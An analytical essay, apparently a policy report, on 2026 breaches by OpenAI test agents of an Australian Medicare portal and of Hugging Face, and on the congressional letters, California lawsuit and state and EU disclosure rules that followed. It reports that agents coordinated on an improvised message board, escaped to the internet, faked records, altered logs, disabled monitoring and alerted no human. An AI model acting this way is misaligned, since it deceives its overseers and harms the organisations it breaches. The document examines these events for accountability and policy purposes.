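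He made several promises, listed in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated, review its agents' tests back to November 2025, and monitor new models more closely during training. The review will be the easiest promise to check, since it has a start date and ought to produce a list of incidents. "Immediately" is vaguer. The committee could have asked whether OpenAI would notify affected parties when a monitoring system raises an alert or only once a person at OpenAI decides the alert was real.

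Seven weeks later, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of the government's own emails, which Senator Fatima Payman had asked for. They also embarrassed the government. OpenAI had written to an inbox where Services Australia receives security tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the officials responsible for national cyber-security heard about the message nine days after OpenAI sent it. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

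Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and the emails don't undermine that complaint. Services Australia spent much of the nine days checking that the weakness was real, whereas OpenAI had known about the incident for at least 29 days before it wrote. But without the emails, the public would have heard mainly about the company's part of the delay.

OpenAI used the agency's channel for reporting security weaknesses. People who write to such an inbox have usually spotted a possible weakness, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used one. Had OpenAI also copied in the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the message would have reached someone with reason to treat it as urgent. Kwon accepted at the hearing that the company should use "all the right channels" in future.

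### Waiting for the facts

Kwon said OpenAI had held back because it wanted to "understand more of the facts" before speaking to the people affected. Waiting has some merit. An agency that receives many false alarms will take the next one less seriously, and OpenAI was looking through billions of agent runs, any of which could have been misread. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations. Lawyers will also worry that an early statement may be wrong and end up in a lawsuit. Publicly announcing a weakness before it is fixed could also help real attackers.

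That last worry doesn't apply to a private message to the victim, who is best placed to fix the weakness and check the logs before they expire. OpenAI's email of 10 September described in general terms how the model had got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing. Checking for signs of access to patients' records probably took the company the longest, but it could have written in August to say that it was still checking. Services Australia confirmed the weakness about five days after the email arrived, so a warning on 12 August might have let it do so by the 17th. Instead, the weakness was still there in September, and others could have found it.

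A useful first notice can be very short. It needs the name of the system, the approximate time, what the agent seems to have done, what the company doesn't know yet, a contact person, and a date for the next update. If the company marks the notice as preliminary, it can correct the details later without much embarrassment. European data-protection law already allows companies to report a breach in stages. Kwon eventually agreed with the case for early notice, telling the committee it was "better to inform even with partial information".

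OpenAI seems to have believed this by September, at least in principle. It sent the email to Services Australia on Wednesday 9 September, California time. That same day, according to The Next Web, the company was asking Congress to require written notice whenever a model gets round security controls.

Prompt notice would have fixed only part of the Australian delay, though. For up to 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so a reporting duty that starts at discovery would not have helped during that time. Such a duty might even make things worse by giving companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI did look after the Hugging Face incident, and in early October Information Age put the cost of the company's review of past agent activity at more than US$500,000 a day. Australia's planned AI legislation would combine compulsory incident reporting with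 a regulator that checks developers' safety controls, according to the Czech-language Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Those checks could give developers more reason to look for incidents.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He also said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so its reporting speed there was untested. But Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations' systems, so the committee could have asked him for the dates on which the company discovered each break-in and told the victim.

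### The Hugging Face inquiries

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI's first disclosures suggested a much smaller incident than the one described on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report. Two organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had also examined the incident, and METR published their findings the same day. Readers learned that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

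According to The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's report, the agents started the message board on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission, but didn't understand the implications. The summary gives 8 July as the date OpenAI restarted its cyber-security evaluations, after rebuilding the affected service. Within days the agents were using stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. The company had therefore seen the first sign about seven weeks before it understood what was happening.

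OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing dates that reflect badly on it, but it chose what to include, and readers can't see what it left out. The victim's announcement on 16 July came before the alert on 19 July, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The messages between the two companies would show who told whom, and when.

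#### Outside reviewers with limited access

METR and Redwood could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Casar (2026), the Texas Democrat who led the House letter in August, complained in a second letter that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. He said they couldn't see all the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message board's first weeks. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, cited the New York Times as saying they were limited to a single week of data, but Casar's dates span two and a half weeks. Someone may have confused the length of the visit with the period under study, but OpenAI could easily clear this up by publishing the terms it set.

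Even so, the outside reviewers told the public a good deal. Casar drew on the August reports for the findings that agents had faked records of their actions, some had tried to alter logs to avoid detection, and none had alerted a human. METR also said it didn't know whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. A reviewer with no legal powers can make such a report more useful by listing everything it asked for and did not get, so that someone with subpoena power knows what to demand first.

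Researchers without any access to OpenAI found more. According to Blumenthal, they discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Agents can misidentify themselves, so the posts alone don't prove who ran the agents, but OpenAI could compare the posts with its logs. Researchers later said they had found at least ten more undisclosed sites.

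#### Letters

OpenAI answered the House letter of 10 August on 31 August, a week late, and referred the members to its technical presentation, its blog post and the outside reports. It didn't release the logs they had asked for. On 2 September Casar listed nine points still open, including how often models had got onto the internet without permission and whether the company had told any government agency about the incident. He pointed out that a footnote in OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

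Some of the original questions made it easier for OpenAI to avoid answering. The first had eight parts. Another, in the full text from Casar (2026), asked OpenAI to guarantee that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly do. The last was probably the best: "What does OpenAI still not know about the Hugging Face incident?" Investigators could use the answer to decide where to look next, and a company would take a great risk by claiming to know everything.

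Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI his own letter on 9 September. He asked 16 questions and requested internal communications, technical information and company policies, all by 1 October. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). As a chair from the majority party, he was better placed than Casar to get a subpoena, but his letter alone could not compel OpenAI to respond. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

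Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers. If OpenAI used all the time it had, senators had to question witnesses without those answers. A hearing two or three weeks later could have examined them, or OpenAI's failure to send any. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators agreed, but the hearing "closed without agreement on next steps", according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Hawley spent much of the hearing arguing that developers should be liable for the damage their agents do.

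#### Subpoenas

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one at the end of September as part of a wider inquiry into cyber-security incidents involving the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI said it would provide information and looked forward to working with Bonta's office.

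On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges in the complaint that the state's subpoenas produced only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages to outsiders, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

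The lawsuit revealed a number that Casar had been trying to get since August. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents it was testing. The company had publicly reported 27 by the time Bonta sued, so the public knew of at most a third. The difference may matter less than it seems, because IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 are cases the company itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some could be trivial, but outsiders can't tell without a list of the date, system and outcome of each one.

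The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has similar powers. It can demand documents and testimony, and order a company to file a written report even when it suspects no particular offence. If a company refuses, the commission can take it to federal court. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Its investigations are normally confidential, so it may already hold the best evidence without the public or Congress knowing.

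| Inquiry | What it could compel from OpenAI | What it is publicly known to have got |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | Nothing | A late reply that Casar says left nine points open |
| Hawley's subcommittee | Nothing by letter, but documents and testimony with a subpoena | No published reply |
| California attorney general | Documents and answers, through a judge if necessary | The figure of more than 80 incidents, and papers the state calls inadequate |
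| Federal Trade Commission | Documents, testimony and written reports, through a judge if necessary | Nothing |
| METR and Redwood | Nothing | Supervised access to some of the records |

Bonta's lawsuit should get the state more information than his subpoena did. Each side in a civil case can normally question the other's employees under oath and ask the judge to enforce its requests for documents. But this can take years, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees any of the evidence.

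#### Redactions and remaining gaps

OpenAI has good reasons to black out some things, such as technical details that would help somebody repeat the attack, or information about other victims. It also has an obvious interest in hiding anything that makes it look negligent, and a reader can't tell which reason lies behind a particular redaction. American courts deal with this by making parties list the documents they withhold and give a reason for each. A committee can ask for a similar list, and for its staff to read the full version in private. Casar noted that the August reports described the agents' task and scoring incentives but didn't release either, and he could have asked OpenAI why.

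Some answers have come out since the letters. In August House members asked whether models had disabled OpenAI's monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It isn't clear that these were the cases the members had in mind. California's complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem but was still slow to stop it.

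The Next Web suggested that investigators should now ask who authorised the restart on 8 July, and whether anyone passed the late-May warning to senior managers. These questions are narrow, and OpenAI's report gives the dates, so the company could probably answer them in a page.

### Employees as sources

Blumenthal began his first question to OpenAI with an unnamed employee's statement to Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked for a description of every incident in which agents had escaped and done something unauthorised. Two months later, California's complaint gave a figure of more than 80. The employee had let outsiders know that there were incidents to ask about without leaking a log or a technical secret.

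Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, was a different sort of source. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years and said both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley referred to the latest warnings from researchers in his letter to Altman.

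No document can confirm Coxon's forecast to New York's council that humanity would probably lose control of AI, but knowing that someone who worked inside two of the laboratories believes it is useful. His claim about priorities is easier to investigate. Members could ask him to describe an occasion when managers put a launch ahead of a safety concern, and to say who was in the meeting and what anyone wrote down. They could then demand those records. Insiders see only part of a company and may have a grievance, so a committee should treat what they say as a lead until a document or a second person supports it.

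#### Legal protection

California's Senate Bill 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use contracts to silence them. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with suitable authority inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

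An engineer who had noticed the Medicare breach in June might not have qualified, because the breach, though serious, was far below that threshold and the engineer might not have worked on safety. An older California law would probably have been more useful. It protects employees in general when they report a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or testify about one to a public body that is investigating. An engineer could reasonably suspect that breaking into a government website is illegal. Neither law protects someone who goes straight to a journalist.

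Federal law has no equivalent specifically for AI workers. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares in November, because employees of listed companies can report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency or to Congress. This protection covers a report about a safety problem only if the problem also involves misleading investors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had argued for similar protections in a 2024 open letter. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

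#### Confidentiality agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. After Vox published the terms that May, Altman apologised, and the company said it would not enforce them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common. Companies need them to protect trade secrets, but an engineer may not know whether a failed safety test counts as one, and asking the company's lawyers would reveal that the engineer was thinking of disclosing it. Employees can still be sued for a disclosure after they resign.

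If a witness is bound by a confidentiality agreement, a committee can help by issuing a "friendly subpoena" at the witness's request. The subpoena overrides the agreement, so the witness can testify without appearing to have chosen to break a promise. The committee should still check the testimony against the company's records. It should also tell the witness beforehand that a subpoena won't stop a former employer from refusing to give a reference.

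## What the law requires developers to disclose

OpenAI has decided most of what the public has learned about its agents' break-ins and when the public learned it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union take away some of that choice. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply with it.

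The American columns below follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The European column combines the Act with the code's chapter on the most capable models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
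| What they publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | The same | A summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary |
| What only an authority sees | Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
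| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

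### Who has to comply

The operations in the table are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Outsiders can only estimate the total, so the states depend largely on developers to identify themselves. The revenue test is easier to apply. It includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with modest sales can still meet the test if it belongs to a large group.

A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model. But in both states the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company faces no fine under these acts for failing to comply.

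Europe's threshold is ten times lower. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed its strictest duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

New York's law resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to. She signed a stricter version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that earlier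 versions had fines starting at $10 million and rising to $30 million. The final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Something similar had happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor bill, SB 1047. ZwillGen says that bill had a 72-hour reporting deadline and set penalties as a percentage of a model's computing cost. Both states ended up with a weaker law than legislators had first passed, though neither governor rejected disclosure itself.

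New York added some provisions of its own. From January, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with the new office. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a listed company need only name owners of 50% or more. Anthropic, as a listed company, will therefore have to disclose much less about its owners than OpenAI. Developers also pay the office's running costs, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

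### What readers in Sacramento and Brussels get to see

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages models that might get round its oversight. The transparency report that comes with each new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also state the extent to which outsiders took part in the assessments, though a developer may lawfully report that none did. Developers can include all this in the system card, the long technical document that many already publish with a model.

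The framework clause requires more than disclosure. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and the state can fine it for failing to. The state can therefore hold a company to commitments it wrote itself, at least until the company changes them. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. The ban is wider than perjury law because it can cover a statement that is true but misleading, as Bronston's was. It also isn't limited to documents the act requires, so the attorney general might try to apply it to a letter to a committee. The company would probably argue that the constitutional right to petition the government protects the letter.

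The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the documents required of general-purpose model providers in Europe: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the code or show that they comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

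A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, and may redact it only on the grounds of national-security law. The report must argue that the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that argument would fail. It must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what a score was based on. The signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

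The European public is entitled to much less information than EU officials are. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A German reader may therefore learn more from the documents a company publishes for California, even though EU officials know far more than California officials do.

### Would the Australian access have been reportable?

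On the published facts, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report its agent's access to the Medicare statistics portal.

The act requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", of which it defines four kinds. Two involve a death or an injury following either unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control. A third is harm above the act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agent's actions fit none of these three kinds.

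The remaining definition does not require a victim. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got past a website's defences, and OpenAI's failure to notice for weeks does not amount to being deceived by it. New York copied all four definitions, so the result would be the same under its act even if the act had been in force.

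The Hugging Face attack fits better, because agents there faked records or tried to alter logs. The evaluation was meant to test hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge this.

Europe's code is the most likely to cover the Medicare case. Signatories must report "a serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that their model was involved, and the code gives cyberattacks as an example. The code expressly includes model versions with few or no safeguards, so the agent's lack of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models wouldn't exempt OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the breach wasn't serious, because it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. It could also argue that an Australian website has little to do with the European market, which is central to the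 definition of systemic risk in the European Union's *Article 55*. The duty is therefore unclear, though I expect a cautious lawyer would file a report anyway.

That uncertainty is a wider problem with the European rules. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the Act's terms for serious incidents as vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems clarifies them a little. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, it treats disruption to critical infrastructure as serious if, for example, it creates an imminent threat to life. The Medicare access would not meet that test, so the code's two-day deadline for infrastructure would not apply.

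OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. If all three laws had covered it, and the deadlines had run from that date, the reports would have been due as follows:

| Rule | Would it have covered the access? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | No, on the published facts | 15 August |
| EU code | Arguably | 17 August |
| SB 53 | No, on the published facts | 27 August |
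| OpenAI's actual email to Services Australia | | 10 September |

Even a report made on time would have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento. None of these three incident-reporting rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, the body that could fix the portal.

### Choices in designing a disclosure duty

The high thresholds in the American acts exclude most of the visible harm AI has done so far. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with cases that include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's entire code. Neither would come near a billion dollars. A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, some of them trivial, but officials would also learn about smaller failures that may precede a large one. Europe's code calls for signatories to report relevant patterns they have detected,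 including near misses, but neither American act has an equivalent.

#### Public or confidential

Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Companies will describe a failure more frankly if rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read the report, and some details could help an attacker. But the public can't use those laws to check whether a company reported an incident at all. Casar had to ask OpenAI whether it had told any government agency about the Hugging Face incident.

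California's compromise is a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, starting in January 2027. This may be hard to write because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of one incident will identify the company, while readers will learn very little from a bare count. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives that state's office more discretion. From 2028, its yearly report can include anything the office considers relevant to frontier-model safety, except trade secrets and similar information.

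#### On a schedule or after an event

A duty to report incidents depends on the company noticing an incident and classifying it correctly. New York tries to limit delay by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline starts at "discovering" the incident. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent online without permission but missed the implications. If those facts had met the legal definition of an incident, New York could have argued that its deadline ran from that day, while in California the company could more easily have said that it discovered the incident in July.

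Scheduled reports avoid part of this problem, because the company has to write something even in a quarter when it thinks nothing happened, but they are a poor way to deliver urgent news. The European code combines the two approaches. After the first incident report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

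#### At release or from first internal use

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for use. A company can therefore use a model for its own research for months before it has to publish a report, and it never has to publish one if it doesn't release the model. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it never had to publish a report on the model that apparently worried it most. The state may still learn something about such a model from the confidential quarterly summaries, which cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

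#### Free text or fixed fields

California's incident form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A single date leaves out much of what investigators needed in the OpenAI cases. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has separate fields for when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it realised it had to report it, so an official could see any delay immediately. Fixed fields also let officials compare companies, but they work badly for events that nobody foresaw, such as 1,200 agents setting up a message board. A good form would therefore also have room for a narrative.

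### Models that only the developer uses

The break-ins of 2026 happened before release or inside the companies, where public reports are weakest. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tries to work out what a useful report on models used internally would contain. It points out that SB 53 and the European code both cover internal use but don't specify which facts a company should disclose.

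Under their definition, an internally deployed model is one that carries out "privileged tasks", such as writing training code, generating training data or running safety tests, even if customers can use the same model. The usual definition covers only models that nobody outside the company can use, so it would exclude a model that is on sale to the public but is also being used to build its successor.

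They sort the questions a company should answer into four groups, on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Since a full answer would be burdensome, they put four questions first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

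The last of these questions is the best, because the answer would be a number that somebody could later check. The question about safeguards is more open-ended. A company could answer it by describing six kinds of monitoring without mentioning that agents had switched one of them off. The longer list would help, since it includes a question about how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards.

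Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. They argue that a separate periodic report would be better than a section in the system card, because much internal work is not tied to a particular launch. If little changed in a quarter, a short update would be enough. The company would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

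The paper concedes that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company writes, but says developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because false statements would leave a written record. I think this is too optimistic. OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the incidents that California says it admitted to. A report can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, and a written record deters a company only if it expects someone to check that record against the facts. The paper does call for stronger outside checks, and cites a METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models.

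### Fines compared with revenue

In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual revenue rate at $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, it would earn enough to pay California's maximum fine of $1 million in about 11 minutes and New York's maximum of $3 million in about 34. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

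The comparison is rough because a run rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year and is not audited turnover. Europe's percentage applies to the preceding financial year, when a fast-growing company will have earned much less. The penalty figures are also maximums, and in all three places the penalty is supposed to reflect how serious the breach was.

American fines can add up because they apply to each violation. If a developer failed to report 80 qualifying incidents and each counted separately, California could seek $80 million. New York could seek $238 million, with the first violation at $1 million and the other 79 at $3 million each. At Anthropic's revenue rate, the California total equals 15 hours of revenue and the New York total just under two days.

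Financial penalties alone will not make any large developer obey these acts. A lawsuit by the attorney general might worry a developer more, because the state could obtain its internal messages and customers would read about the case. A listed company would also have to consider what to tell its investors. Even so, a maximum penalty of $1 million gives the state little leverage over a developer that has already decided it is safer not to disclose.

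### Enforcement so far

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so no developer can have broken it. In Europe, the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. California has been able to enforce its law for eleven months, the longest of the three.

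An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. As a precaution, OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company's own framework then called for safeguards against the model acting on its own account, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the act.

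If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke the law by failing to follow the framework it wrote. But the act provides no official interpretation of that framework, and a watchdog can't take the question to court because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

In November, Bonta sued the same company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, calling the company a public nuisance. The older law of public nuisance appeals to the state because it lets a judge order a company to change what it does, whereas SB 53's remedy for a disclosure breach is a fine. The subpoenas that preceded the suit rest on Bonta's general powers as attorney general. SB 53 entitles the state to certain reports but creates no new power to demand the records behind them.

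### How disclosure can fail

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows one weakness of making companies obey their own frameworks. A developer can be fined for breaking a precise commitment, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will not release" with "we will consider appropriate measures". California's SB 53 requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York's version requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, and the state's new office could make rules defining how much detail is needed. In California, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that a vague framework was not "compliant".

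Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cyber-security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can recover it later. But the developer decides what is "necessary" to remove, and neither state requires anyone to check that decision.

The information may also go unread. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure often fails because ordinary people ignore it. That objection is strong for the small print on a loan but weaker for AI disclosures, because a few journalists, rival engineers and researchers can read a system card on everyone else's behalf, as the Midas Project did.

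This objection is stronger against the confidential reports, which have no such readers, because a regulator that can't question an argument about acceptable risk will end up just filing it. California's Office of Emergency Services, better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, must review incident reports, but the act requires it only to receive and protect the quarterly summaries of internal risk. The European code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that urgent deadlines left nobody there assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

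### Security and trade secrets

Developers' most serious objection is that an informative report would help the wrong people. A description of how a company monitors its agents could show a hacker, or a future model that reads it, how to evade that monitoring. Rivals who learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might conclude that a breakthrough was near and speed up their own work.

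Charnock and colleagues reply that these risks depend on the audience and the level of detail. A company can say publicly that it monitors its agents but share the monitor's design only with a regulator or an outside evaluator. It can describe a new family of models after a short delay, or give computing power as a rough proportion. They add that outside scrutiny can improve security, citing David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

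This answers the objection to public reports better than the objection to confidential ones, which is that a government office holding unredacted reports from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for spies. California restricts access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know" and requires only summaries, which limits what a thief could take. Europe requires much more information, so it has more to protect.

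In December 2025, xAI sued over another Californian law, which requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. It claimed, among other things, that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That claim would be weaker against SB 53 because SB 53 allows redactions.

### Federal attempts to block state laws

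Many in Washington want to replace or remove the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. The list was to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, which is an obvious ground for challenging SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.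 The White House followed in March 2026 with proposals for a federal law.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge. Its free-speech argument has some support. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the state was in effect compelling them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that its view of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California would answer that it is asking for a company's safety procedures, as it might ask a chemical plant for its own, and that courts have usually allowed governments to require factual information about a business. I think California has a stronger case for requiring incident reports, which are mostly factual, than for requiring frameworks.

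Congress could settle by statute whether federal rules replace state ones, and SB 53 itself yields wherever federal law overrides it. The Democrats who take control in January are more likely to want a substantial federal standard in exchange for giving up the state ones. California objects to Washington overriding its laws, but SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, so it doesn't block the New York City Council's bills.

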